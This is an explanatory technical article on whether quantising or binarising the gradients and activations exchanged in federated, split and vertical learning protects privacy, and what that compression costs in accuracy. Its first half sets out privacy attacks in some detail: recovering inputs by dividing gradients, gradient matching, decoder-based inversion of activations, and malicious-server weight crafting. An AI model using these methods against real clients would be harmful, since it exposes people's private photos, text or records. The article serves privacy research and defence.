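# Quantising and binarising gradients and activations as a privacy defence in collaborative training

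## What is exchanged in collaborative training, and how can it reveal the data?

Collaborative training lets several parties train one machine-learning model without pooling their raw data. For example, phones can jointly improve a keyboard's next-word prediction, and hospitals can build a shared diagnostic model. The parties exchange gradients or activations computed from their data. Gradients give the direction and amount by which each model parameter should change to reduce the model's error. Activations are the values that a layer of a neural network outputs for a given input.

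The gradients and activations exchanged in collaborative training are large, so engineers compress them. Quantisation replaces each number with one of a small set of levels, so that it takes fewer bits. Binarisation uses only two levels, usually representing the number's sign. Since 2019, researchers have reconstructed whole photographs and sentences from gradients, and inputs can also be recovered from activations. Because a message with fewer bits should reveal less, compression might protect privacy as well as save bandwidth. How well it does so depends on what the messages contain before compression and how attackers try to extract data from them.

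### One training step in each set-up

A neural network is a chain of layers, each with weights that training adjusts. One training step runs a small batch of examples through the layers, measures the error (the loss), computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight, and shifts the weights slightly against that gradient. Collaborative set-ups differ in where they divide this step between the parties.

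In federated learning every client holds the whole model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed it for phones. Each round, a server sends the current weights $w_t$ to a random fraction of the clients. In the simplest version, FedSGD, client $k$ computes the average gradient $g_k$ over its own $n_k$ examples and uploads it, and the server applies

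$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k ,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $n$ the total number of examples. In the more economical version, federated averaging or FedAvg, each client takes many small steps alone before it uploads its changed weights, and the server averages those. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*, use the word "gradient" for the total change in weights as well, and "gradient inversion" likewise covers both cases.

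Either way, the upload has one number per model parameter, however much data the client has. One of the digit-recognition networks that McMahan and colleagues tested has 1,663,370 parameters, or about 6.7 MB at 32 bits each. They expected phones to upload at 1 MB per second or less. At one bit per parameter, the upload would be about 0.2 MB.

Some models are too big for a phone to store, let alone train. Split learning gives the client only the first few layers and leaves the rest on the server. *FedLite* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) describes one training step of a common variant, SplitFed. The client runs its batch through its own layers and sends the server the output of the last one, the cut layer. This output is called smashed data. The client usually sends the labels too. The server runs the remaining layers, computes the loss, updates its own weights, and returns the gradient of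 the loss with respect to the smashed data. The client uses this to compute the gradients of its own layers. The clients then upload those gradients so that all copies of their layers stay the same.

With $B$ examples in a batch and $d$ activations per example, the client uploads $Bd$ numbers, plus one for each parameter in its part of the model. In the handwriting experiment of Wang and colleagues, $d$ is 9,216 and $B$ is 20, so the client uploads 184,320 activations per step. That is roughly ten times the number of parameters in the client's layers, which contain 1.6% of the network's parameters.

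Split learning saves memory but may not save bandwidth. Singh, Vepakomma and colleagues (2019), in *Detailed comparison of communication efficiency of split learning and federated learning*, calculated when it does. If federated clients exchange the model once per pass over their data and split-learning clients do not synchronise their layers, split learning moves less data when the model has more parameters than a client's number of examples times the activations per example. For a client with 500 images and 9,216 activations per image, the two methods would move the same amount of data if the model had about 4.6 million parameters.

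Vertical federated learning suits parties that hold different information about the same people, such as a bank and a hospital with shared customers. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) and *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describe essentially the same procedure. The parties first run private set intersection, a cryptographic protocol that finds the people they have in common without disclosing the others. One party, the active party, has the labels and picks a batch of these people. Every other party runs its features for the batch through its own small network and sends the resulting embedding to the active party. The active party joins the embeddings, runs a top network on them, computes the loss and sends each party the gradient with respect to that party's embedding.

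The size of an upload is the batch size $B$ times the length of the embedding. Castiglia, Das and colleagues (2022) note in *Compressed-VFL* that uploads can total terabytes over a training run, and they treat split learning as the special case with a single party. Some schemes need fewer rounds because each party takes several steps between exchanges, but every party then needs all the parties' embeddings and the server's model $\theta_0$. *Flexible Vertical Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Parties* (2022) gives the communication in such a round for $K$ parties as $K(|\theta_0| + B\sum_k O_k)$, where $O_k$ is the length of party $k$'s embedding. These schemes are less private because the embeddings reach all the parties and not only the server.

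| Set-up | What a client or party sends | What it gets back | Numbers uploaded per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Gradient or new weights for the whole model | Updated model | One per model parameter |
| Split learning | Smashed data, usually with labels | Gradient at the cut layer | Batch size × activations per example, plus the client's layers if clients synchronise |
| Vertical federated learning | Embedding of its own features | Gradient with respect to that embedding | Batch size × embedding length |

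Two differences matter for privacy. A federated upload combines the whole batch, or many batches, into one vector, whereas smashed data and embeddings contain a separate row for each example. A federated client can also use the finished model alone, while the parties in vertical learning must keep sending embeddings for every prediction, so their exposure continues after training.

### Reading an input off a gradient by division

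In a 2016 footnote, McMahan and colleagues pointed out that if a model takes word counts as its input, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed. The leak is much worse for a fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input, and a few lines of algebra can show this.

Such a layer turns an input vector $x$ into outputs $a_j = \sum_i W_{ji} x_i + b_j$, where $W$ are the weights and $b_j$ is the bias, a constant that the layer adds to output $j$. Write $\delta_j$ for the derivative of the loss $\ell$ with respect to $a_j$. Nudging the weight $W_{ji}$ moves $a_j$ by $x_i$ times the nudge, and nudging the bias moves $a_j$ one for one. By the chain rule,

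$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{ji}} = \delta_j x_i , \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_j} = \delta_j ,$$

and therefore, whenever $\delta_j$ is not zero,

$$x_i = \frac{\partial \ell / \partial W_{ji}}{\partial \ell / \partial b_j} .$$

If the input is (0.2, 0.7, 0.5) and $\delta_j$ is −0.3, the client uploads weight gradients of (−0.06, −0.21, −0.15) and a bias gradient of −0.3. An attacker can recover the input exactly by dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient, without knowing the weights or the label.

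*Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) proved that this works for any fully connected layer, whatever comes before or after it. The division returns the raw data if the layer comes first, and the representation that the earlier layers produced if it comes last, as in most image classifiers.

For a batch rather than a single example, the division returns a weighted mixture of the inputs, $\sum_i \alpha_i x_i$. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, point out that the weights $\alpha_i$ always sum to one, and use this to narrow down where the true inputs can lie. A mixture of 64 photographs is unrecognisable, and for a while large batches seemed to protect the data.

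Batches protect individual examples less than they seemed to. Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for any negative value, and an example that leaves a neuron at zero adds nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one example in the batch activates a neuron, dividing that neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient returns that example alone. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) recover one such example, subtract its contribution from the whole gradient, and then look for neurons where only one example remains. Without tampering with the network or its training, they recovered 94–100% of ImageNet batches of up to 128 pictures, with the labels. The attack requires the network's first layer to be a fully connected ReLU layer, and it needs an exact gradient from a single step.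 Most image networks begin with convolutions instead, so the result is most worrying for models of tabular records.

Compression interferes with this calculation. If the client sends only signs, the division returns only the sign of each $x_i$, which is always positive or zero for pixel values between 0 and 1. However, attackers have another method that does not need exact ratios.

### Matching gradients

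Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, treated inversion as a search. The server knows the model $F$ and its weights $W$, because it sent them out. It invents a random "dummy" input $x'$ and label $y'$, computes the gradient that a client with this data would have uploaded, and compares it with the gradient $\nabla W$ that actually arrived. Then it changes the dummy data, leaving the model alone, to shrink the gap:

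$$x'^{*}, y'^{*} = \arg\min_{x',\,y'} \left\| \frac{\partial \ell(F(x',W),\,y')}{\partial W} - \nabla W \right\|^2 .$$

After up to 1,200 iterations, the noise had turned into near-copies of the private pictures, on four image collections that included faces. For text, the attack searched among word embeddings and then looked up the nearest real word. On the language model BERT, it had almost fully recovered three sentences from a conference website after 30 iterations. Zhu and colleagues also pointed out that in training without a central server, any neighbour that receives gradients can carry out this attack. They tested several defences, including low-precision gradients.

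The demonstration had weaknesses. The search has to differentiate through a gradient, which requires a smooth network, so Zhu and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smooth function and removed the strides from the convolutions. They ran the attack on randomly initialised weights. Batches slowed it down because a batch of $N$ examples has $N!$ equally good orderings, so they updated one dummy example at a time to make it converge.

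Geiping and colleagues wanted an attack that worked on the networks people really train. Their argument was that the length of a gradient mostly reflects how far training has come, while its direction carries the information about the example. So they dropped the squared distance and compared directions, using the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

$$\arg\min_{x\in[0,1]^n}\; 1-\frac{\langle \nabla_\theta L_\theta(x,y),\, \nabla_\theta L_\theta(x^*,y)\rangle}{\|\nabla_\theta L_\theta(x,y)\|\;\|\nabla_\theta L_\theta(x^*,y)\|}+\alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x) .$$

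Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x^*$ is the private image and $x$ is the attacker's current guess. The last term penalises total variation (TV), the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. This steers the search towards smooth images rather than noisy ones, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. With this objective, the attack recovered recognisable ImageNet images from the gradients of a trained ResNet-152, a standard deep network. The results varied a lot between images. Two photographs of tench came back clearly, but a black swan hardly at all. Even when a client averaged the gradients of 100 images, several remained recoverable.

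A rough count suggests why gradients can reveal training data. Geiping and colleagues compare the number of parameters with the number of pixels, and most vision models have far more parameters than an image has pixels. Even after binarisation, a gradient of the 1,663,370-parameter network above has as many bits as about 265 raw images of the handwritten digits it was trained to read. Many of those bits are surely redundant, so the count alone proves nothing, but it is a reason to doubt that one bit per number is too little to reveal the data.

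*Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) showed that the cosine attack relies on two strong assumptions, that the attacker knows the private labels and the batch-normalisation statistics (the mean and spread of the activations in the private batch). The attack is much weaker when these assumptions fail. The assumption about labels is milder, because a server can often compute the label of a single example from the last layer's gradient. FedAvg also makes the attack harder, because the server receives the sum of many steps and has to simulate the client's local training. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) calls it "strong simulation" when the server knows the learning rate, batch size and number of passes, and so can imitate the client closely. In many deployments the server would know these settings, since somebody has to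 give them to the clients.

### Inverting activations with a decoder

In vertical learning, the parties do not exchange gradients of the whole model. Both Castiglia and colleagues and *Flexible Vertical Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Parties* conclude that the federated gradient attacks cannot be used there, but add that embeddings may be open to a different attack. That attack, feature inversion, reconstructs an input from the activations it produced.

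The usual tool is a decoder, a second neural network that learns to undo the first. The attacker starts from auxiliary data, meaning data similar to the private data that it already holds: public portraits, say, if the clients have private ones. It runs every auxiliary input $u$ through the client's layers $f$ and so obtains pairs of activations and known inputs. On these pairs it trains the decoder $D$:

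$$\min_D \sum_u \left\| D(f(u)) - u \right\|^2 .$$

The attacker then feeds a real client's smashed data $z$ into the decoder, and $D(z)$ is the reconstruction. Once the decoder is trained, the attack takes little compute because there is no new problem to solve for each victim. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *HashVFL*, attribute the leak to the correlation between intermediate representations and raw data, which neural networks capture well. A decoder trained on faces will output a face whatever it receives, so some of the detail in a reconstruction may come from the auxiliary faces and not from the victim.

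Castiglia and colleagues note that the attacker needs only black-box access to $f$, meaning it can run $f$ without seeing inside it. An attacker that has the weights can skip the decoder and search for an input whose activations match $z$, much as in gradient matching. According to Geiping and colleagues, when $z$ comes from a deep layer, this search tends to recover only the general composition and dominant colours of an image.

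They also proved that, for a classifier ending in a fully connected layer, inverting a gradient is strictly easier than inverting the activations of the last convolutional layer, because the division shown earlier recovers those activations from the gradient and the attacker also has the rest of the gradient. This does not make split learning safer. Its clients typically cut the network early, where activations still resemble the input, and they send a separate row for every example, so the attacker does not have to separate the examples. In Wang and colleagues' handwriting experiment, each 28-by-28-pixel image becomes 9,216 activations, nearly twelve per pixel. Even when binarised, these take up 9,216 bits, more than the 6,272 bits of the raw image.

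### What the attacker knows and does

Most of this research assumes an honest-but-curious server, one that follows the protocol but tries to learn the clients' data from what it receives. Geiping and colleagues allow the server to store and study each client's update, but not to alter the model's architecture or send out weights other than the ones actually learned. Yue and colleagues assume that the server has ample computing power and can use public data and ready-made networks, such as one that removes noise from images.

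A malicious server can depart from the protocol and send clients weights designed to separate single examples within the gradient. Geiping and colleagues consider the attack nearly trivial in this case. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that requires neither a change to the architecture nor auxiliary data. The server chooses the first layer's weights and biases over several rounds, which lets it isolate individual records and check algebraically that each one is genuine. The attack works because clients load whatever weights they receive. Bouros and Liavas point out that clients might notice if they inspect the model. This risk of detection is the main reason to keep studying passive attackers.

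Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, also distinguish between passive attackers in split learning, which are harder to detect, and active ones, which have more control. A malicious split-learning server can steer the client's layers through the gradients it returns, as in the feature-space hijacking attack. In vertical learning, the gradients sent to the passive parties can also leak information about labels those parties are not supposed to know, although Zhao and colleagues found this signal informative only early in training.

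What the attacker knows matters as much as what it is allowed to do, and it varies by set-up. A federated server always has the model weights. In SplitFed the server also has the client's layers. In plain split learning each side can keep its layers private, in which case a passive server has no direct way to produce training pairs for a decoder. Auxiliary data is easy to find for faces or street scenes but much harder to find for rare medical images. Bouros and Liavas raise this problem with gradient attacks that rely on a pretrained image generator, because training the generator requires data similar to the private data.

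The server has to decode or average the compressed messages, so it is sensible to assume that it also knows exactly how the clients produced them. An attack designed with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack. Success against only those attacks that ignore the compression is weak evidence that a defence protects the data.

### Measuring how much came back

Researchers score a reconstruction by comparing it with the original. The plainest score is the mean squared error, MSE, the average over all pixels of the squared difference between the two images. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, puts the same information on a logarithmic scale, in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

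$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}} ,$$

so a higher PSNR means a closer copy, and a tenfold drop in MSE adds 10 dB. An MSE of 0.004 converts to about 24 dB, 0.014 to about 18.5 dB, and 0.116 to about 9.4 dB. Square roots make these easier to picture. On the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale, they correspond to a typical pixel error of about 16, 30 and 87 steps. If brightness were spread evenly, a blank mid-grey rectangle would have an MSE of 0.083, so a reconstruction at 0.116 is doing worse than no picture at all.

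Zhu and colleagues report an MSE below 0.03 on all four image collections, which corresponds to a PSNR above 15 dB. An earlier method had an MSE above 0.2, or under 7 dB. Geiping and colleagues compared the squared-distance attack with their own cosine-based attack on 100 small photographs. The squared-distance attack did better on a small, smooth, untrained network, with 46 dB against 18 dB, but worse on a trained ResNet, with 6.9 dB against 13.95 dB.

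Pixel error does not always match how similar two images look to a person. Geiping and colleagues thought that their reconstructions from trained networks looked better than those from untrained ones, although the PSNR was lower. Two other measures are designed to be closer to human perception. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and local pattern in small windows of the two images and equals 1 when they are identical. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) is the distance between a pretrained neural network's internal activations for the two images, so lower values mean the images are more alike. Yue and colleagues use LPIPS because it matches human judgement well, but they warn that an image can score badly on similarity and still reveal its content.

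The basic measure for text is token recovery, the share of the original's tokens (words or pieces of words) that the attacker gets back. Some papers count a token only if it is in the right position, and others report BLEU or ROUGE, which measure how many word sequences the two texts share. For attacks based on exact division, researchers count the recovered records that match a true one. All of these scores need the original, which the experimenter has and the attacker does not. Diana and colleagues stress how much this matters for tabular data, because a wrong row of ages and incomes looks just like a right one, whereas anyone can see when a face is garbled.

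## How are gradients and activations compressed, and what does it cost in accuracy?

Researchers developed the compressors in this section to speed up training over slow connections. The accuracy lost through compression matters for privacy too, because clients who need an accurate model can discard only so much of each message. To show what each compressor discards, we will use the vector $v = (0.6, -0.3, 0.1, -0.05)$, which could be four entries of a gradient or four activations. Its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is about 0.68.

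### Four ways to shorten a vector

Uniform quantisation divides a range $[-c, c]$ into $2^b$ equal intervals, so $b$ bits are enough to identify the interval that contains an entry. The receiver replaces the entry with the midpoint of its interval:

$$Q(v_i) = \Delta\left(\left\lfloor \frac{v_i}{\Delta} \right\rfloor + \frac12\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{2c}{2^b}.$$

If $c$ is the norm and each entry gets two bits, $\Delta$ is 0.34 and the example vector becomes (0.51, −0.17, 0.17, −0.17). The largest possible error per entry is $\Delta/2$, which doubles with each bit removed. *DiLoCoX* (2025), a framework for training large models across distant clusters, also warns that cutting bits linearly often raises the error exponentially.

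Uniform quantisation always rounds 0.1 to 0.17, so the mistake never averages out. Stochastic quantisation rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct. The standard version comes from Alistarh, Grubic and colleagues (2016), in *QSGD*. With $s$ levels above zero, they send

$$Q_s(v_i) = \|v\|_2 \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(v_i)\cdot \xi_i, \qquad \xi_i = \begin{cases} (\ell+1)/s & \text{with probability } s\,|v_i|/\|v\|_2 - \ell,\\ \ell/s & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

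where $\ell$ is the whole number for which $|v_i|/\|v\|_2$ lies between $\ell/s$ and $(\ell+1)/s$. With $s=1$, every entry becomes either zero or plus or minus the full norm. The first entry survives with probability 0.6/0.68, about 0.88, and the others with probabilities of about 0.44, 0.15 and 0.07. On average the receiver gets 0.88 × 0.68 = 0.6 for the first entry, which is exactly right. The likeliest single message is (0.68, 0, 0, 0), which comes up about 39% of the time.

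Sign compression keeps one bit per entry, so the example becomes (1, −1, 1, −1). In *signSGD*, Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018) described it as throwing away the exponent and mantissa of a 32-bit number. In their distributed version, each of $M$ workers sends its signs, the server takes a majority vote on every parameter, and the vote goes back as one bit:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{sign}(g_m)\right).$$

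One-level QSGD has no such saving on the way back, because the sum of $M$ entries that are each −1, 0 or 1 can take $2M+1$ values. Many later schemes send the average magnitude along with the signs, so the receiver gets $\frac{\|v\|_1}{d}\,\mathrm{sign}(v)$, where $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values and $d$ is the number of entries. In the example, this scaled sign is (0.26, −0.26, 0.26, −0.26).

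Sparsification sends only some of the entries. Stich, Cordonnier and Jaggi (2018), in *Sparsified SGD with Memory*, define top-$k$ as

$$(\mathrm{top}_k(v))_i = \begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } |v_i| \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Top-1 turns the example into (0.6, 0, 0, 0). Random-$k$ keeps $k$ entries chosen at random. With either method, the client usually has to send the positions of the kept entries as well as their values. In the digit-recognition network with 1,663,370 parameters, each position takes 21 bits, so the largest 1% of gradient entries take about 0.11 MB, roughly half the size of the full set of signs.

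| Compressor | What the receiver gets for (0.6, −0.3, 0.1, −0.05) | Squared error (the vector's squared norm is 0.46) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 2 bits | (0.51, −0.17, 0.17, −0.17) | 0.04 |
| QSGD, one level | Random; most often (0.68, 0, 0, 0) | 0.25 on average |
| Scaled sign | (0.26, −0.26, 0.26, −0.26) | 0.19 |
| Top-1 | (0.6, 0, 0, 0) | 0.10 |

Top-1 does well here because one entry dominates. If all four entries had the same magnitude, the scaled sign would reproduce them exactly and top-1 would lose three quarters of the squared norm.

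### Why random rounding still lets training converge

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, already works with noisy gradients, since each batch is a random sample of the data. It converges because the noise averages to zero. QSGD has the same property: the expected value of $Q_s(v)$ is $v$, so the quantiser is unbiased and simply adds a second source of noise. Alistarh and colleagues proved how much:

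$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Q_s(v)-v\|_2^2 \;\le\; \min\!\left(\frac{n}{s^2},\frac{\sqrt n}{s}\right)\|v\|_2^2 ,$$

where $n$ is the number of entries. For the example with $s=1$, the bound is twice the squared norm, or 0.93, against an actual expected error of 0.25. With $s=4$ the bound falls to 0.12 and the actual error to 0.025.

For smooth convex problems, the number of training steps that Alistarh and colleagues' theorem requires grows in proportion to the variance bound. In the digit network, one-level QSGD would send on average about 1,290 non-zero entries or fewer per step, out of 1.66 million, but the bound allows the variance to grow by a factor of about 1,290. A client could therefore lose the bandwidth it saves on each message by having to send more messages. Using $s=\sqrt n$ levels instead at most doubles the variance and takes about 2.8 bits per parameter, because the code gives shorter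 codewords to small numbers, which are more common. Even with twice as many steps, the total traffic is 5.7 times smaller than at 32 bits. Alistarh and colleagues also showed that a known lower bound on communication limits how far any scheme can improve on this trade-off.

Practical versions reduce the variance by splitting the gradient into buckets and quantising each one separately, so $n$ in the bound becomes the bucket size. With 512 entries per bucket and 4 bits, the bound is $\sqrt{512}/16 \approx 1.41$. Each bucket needs its own 32-bit scale, which adds a sixteenth of a bit per entry.

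Bernstein and colleagues pointed out that one-bit QSGD inflates the variance by up to $\sqrt{d}$, which is 10,000 for a network with $10^8$ weights, so guarantees of this kind explain little about why the method works in practice. Random-$k$ has the same weakness. The client must multiply the entries it keeps by $d/k$ to keep the gradient estimate unbiased, and Stich and colleagues calculated that training may then need $d/k$ times as many steps.

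### Why signs alone can fail, and how error feedback repairs them

Sign compression is biased because averaging the signs of many gradients does not always give the sign of the average gradient. *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues, 2019) gives simple problems in which this bias makes signSGD fail. Suppose the task is to minimise $f(x) = x/4$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, and the random gradient is 4 with probability 1/4 and −1 with probability 3/4. The average gradient is 0.25, so SGD correctly moves $x$ down on average. The average sign is −0.5, so signSGD moves $x$ up on average. Similarly, if one of four federated clients had gradient 4 and the other three had gradient −1, the majority vote would be negative even though the average gradient is positive.

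Sending the magnitude along with the sign solves this one-dimensional case, because for a single number the scaled sign is the number itself. It does not solve the problem in two dimensions. Karimireddy and colleagues take

$$f(x) = \epsilon\,|x_1+x_2| + |x_1-x_2|, \qquad 0<\epsilon<1 ,$$

and start at (1, 1). The gradient points mostly along (1, −1), with a small part along (1, 1), and its sign is always (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Every step therefore leaves $x_1+x_2$ at 2, and the minimum at (0, 0) stays out of reach for any choice of step sizes. Noise has nothing to do with it, since the exact gradient fails as well.

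The convergence proof for signSGD by Bernstein and colleagues does not contradict this, because it assumes very large batches. They showed that the chance of an entry having the wrong sign is at most $\sigma_i/|g_i|$, the noise divided by the size of the true gradient, and their theorem uses a batch as large as the total number of steps. A phone with a few hundred examples has far too little data for that.

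Error feedback lets training recover what the compressor drops. The client keeps a residual $e_t$, the part of its past updates that it has not yet sent, and adds it to the next update before compressing:

$$p_t = \gamma g_t + e_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \mathcal C(p_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = p_t - \mathcal C(p_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size and $\mathcal C$ the compressor. With the example vector, $\gamma=1$ and the scaled sign, the first message is (0.26, −0.26, 0.26, −0.26) and the residual is (0.34, −0.04, −0.16, 0.21). If the next gradient is the same, the client compresses (0.94, −0.34, −0.06, 0.16). The signs of the last two entries flip, because the first message overshot them.

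The proof rests on one observation. Define $\tilde x_t = x_t - e_t$, the weights that the model would have if the client had sent everything. Substituting the updates above gives $\tilde x_{t+1} = \tilde x_t - \gamma g_t$, which is ordinary SGD apart from the point at which the client computes the gradient. All that remains is to show that $e_t$ stays small. It does so whenever the compressor satisfies

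$$\|\mathcal C(x)-x\|_2^2 \le (1-\delta)\,\|x\|_2^2$$

for some $\delta$ between 0 and 1, meaning that each message carries at least a fraction $\delta$ of the squared norm. For a smooth loss, Karimireddy and colleagues then prove that after $T$ steps

$$\min_{t}\,\mathbb E\|\nabla f(x_t)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{T+1}}\left(2F_0+\frac{L\sigma^2}{2}\right) + \frac{1-\delta}{\delta^2}\cdot\frac{(2L\sigma)^2}{T+1} .$$

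Here $F_0$ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, $L$ is an upper bound on how fast the gradient can change, and $\sigma^2$ is an upper bound on the gradient's expected squared size. The compressor appears only in the last term, which shrinks faster than the first, so in a long enough run, training converges at the same rate as uncompressed SGD. Stich and colleagues had proved a similar result for top-$k$ and random-$k$ on strongly convex problems a year earlier.

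The training time needed for the compression term to fade depends on $\delta$. For top-$k$, $\delta$ is at least $k/d$. For the scaled sign, it is the density of the vector, $\|v\|_1^2/(d\|v\|_2^2)$, which is 0.60 in the example. Karimireddy and colleagues found that the density stayed above 0.13 while they trained an image classifier, so the compression term should fade quickly. For top-1 on a million-parameter network, $1/\delta^2$ is $10^{12}$, so the guarantee is of little practical use.

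Error feedback can weaken privacy because whatever the client withholds from one message goes into later ones, so a server that adds up the messages gets closer to the full sum of the gradients. *Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2020) keeps the residual on the server because, with signs randomised for differential privacy, a client-side residual may increase the leakage. It also found that error feedback does not always help, since it can carry a wrong majority vote into later steps. However, in simulations of federated learning between satellites, *Communication-Efficient Learning for Satellite Constellations* (2025) found that error feedback significantly reduced the final error of quantised training, although coarser quantisers still ended further from the optimum.

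### What changes when the message is an activation

Activations are sent between participants in split learning and vertical learning, and between machines in pipeline parallelism, which trains a large model by placing successive layers on different machines. An error in these activations passes through every remaining layer before any machine computes a gradient.

Unbiased rounding of activations does not guarantee an unbiased gradient. Suppose the rest of the network turns an activation $m$ into the loss $m^3$, whose derivative is $3m^2$. At $m=0.5$ the derivative is 0.75. If the client rounds 0.5 to 0 or 1 with equal probability, the activation is right on average, but the derivative is 0 half the time and 3 the other half, for an average of 1.5. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning Language Models over Slow Networks using Activation Quantization with Guarantees*, point out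 that earlier convergence proofs for compressed activations assumed the gradient was unbiased. The bias is hard to measure or write down, which makes ordinary error feedback difficult to apply.

Their alternative, AQ-SGD, compresses the change in an activation since the last time the same example came up. Both machines store a running copy $m(\xi)$ of the activations for each example $\xi$, and update it with

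$$m(\xi) \leftarrow m(\xi) + Q\big(a(\xi) - m(\xi)\big),$$

where $a(\xi)$ is the current activation. As training settles, activations change less from one pass to the next, so the same number of bits gives a smaller error. This converges at the same $1/\sqrt T$ rate as SGD, without the assumption that gradients are unbiased. Strictly, the proof needs a finer quantiser than the experiments used: about 11 bits for a simple quantiser on a million-dimensional activation, whereas two to four were often enough in practice.

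The activation copies that AQ-SGD stores take about 1 TB for GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the method doesn't help when training passes over the data only once. It would also be a poor privacy defence, because the client sends each example's activations at full precision the first time and then keeps refining the server's copy.

*TAH-QUANT* (2025) drops the stored copies and reduces the quantisation error directly. It splits each token's activations into groups of 64, gives each group its own scale, and uses 4 bits for the 80% of groups that need the most precision and 3 bits for the rest. If a group has an outlier, a value more than twice as large as the next, it first goes through a Hadamard transform, which reversibly mixes the entries to spread the outlier over the whole group. The example vector is exactly at that threshold, and the transform turns it into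 (0.18, 0.53, 0.13, 0.38). Its values now span 0.4 instead of 0.9, so the same number of quantisation levels are less than half as far apart. TAH-QUANT's proof of convergence assumes that the gradient error and its bias stay within limits. Measurements on one fine-tuning run supported this assumption, with a relative squared error below 0.4 and a squared bias below 0.1.

### Training through a sign function

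Binarising activations with the sign function would also stop the client's layers from learning. The function is flat everywhere except at zero, where it jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. By the chain rule, the gradient for every earlier layer is then zero too.

The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which treats the sign function as the identity during the backward pass. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits it to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The estimator is biased. It has the right sign with a single layer of neurons, but this is not guaranteed with several layers.

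Pham, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022), in *Binarizing Split Learning for Data Privacy Enhancement and Computation Reduction*, use a version that passes the gradient on only where the value before binarisation, $z$, lies between −1 and 1:

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial z} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial b}\cdot \mathbf 1_{|z|\le 1}, \qquad b = \mathrm{sign}(z),$$

where $E$ is the loss. They binarise the weights of the client's layers as well. One neuron is enough to follow a step, leaving out the batch normalisation that they apply before the sign. Suppose its stored weights are (0.3, −0.05) and its input is (0.4, 0.9).

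1. The client binarises the weights to (1, −1), computes $z = 0.4 - 0.9 = -0.5$, and sends $b=-1$.
2. The server returns $\partial E/\partial b = -0.2$, meaning that a larger $b$ would lower the loss.
3. Since $|z|$ is below 1, the client uses −0.2 as $\partial E/\partial z$ as well. Multiplying by the input gives the weight gradient (−0.08, −0.18).
4. With a step size of 0.1, the stored weights become (0.308, −0.032).

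The binarised weights are still (1, −1), so this step has not changed the output. After two more identical steps, the second stored weight reaches 0.004, its binarised version flips to 1, and $z$ becomes 1.3. The client now sends $b=1$, as the gradient required. Clients keep full-precision copies of the weights during training because a single update is far too small to flip a binarised weight, and without the copies every update would be lost. At $z=1.3$ the estimator also stops passing gradients back, so this input no longer changes the neuron's weights. The client clips the stored weights to the range −1 to 1 because a weight that had drifted to 50 would take a very long time to change sign.

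After training, the client needs only the binary weights. Full-precision copies may not be essential during training either, since *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026) trains binary-weight language models using a few bits of state instead.

Activations can also be binarised randomly. *Binarized Neural Networks* (2016) sets an activation $x$ to +1 with probability $(x+1)/2$, clipped to between 0 and 1, and to −1 otherwise. For the example vector, the probabilities of +1 are 0.8, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.475. Each bit's expected value equals the original value, as in QSGD, but two of the four bits are almost equally likely to be +1 or −1. The paper mostly uses the deterministic sign, with random bits only for activations during training in some experiments.

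### Measured costs from 8 bits to 1

| Bits per number | Compressed message | Result | Size reduction from 32 bits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Gradient | ResNet-152 on ImageNet: 76.74% accuracy, against 77.0% uncompressed | about 4× | Alistarh and colleagues |
| 4 | Gradient | ResNet-50 on ImageNet: 74.76%, against 74.68% | about 8× | Alistarh and colleagues |
| 2 | Gradient | 1.73 points lower | about 13× | Alistarh and colleagues |
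| 1 | Gradient, scaled sign | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100: 2.21 to 36.35 points lower | about 32× | Karimireddy and colleagues |
| 1 | Gradient, scaled sign with error feedback | Same test: 0.64 to 0.92 points lower | about 32× | Karimireddy and colleagues |
| 4 and 3 | Activations | 1.2-billion-parameter language model: perplexity 20.64, against 20.67 | about 7× | *TAH-QUANT* |
| 3 and 2 | Activations | Training unstable | under 15× | *TAH-QUANT* |

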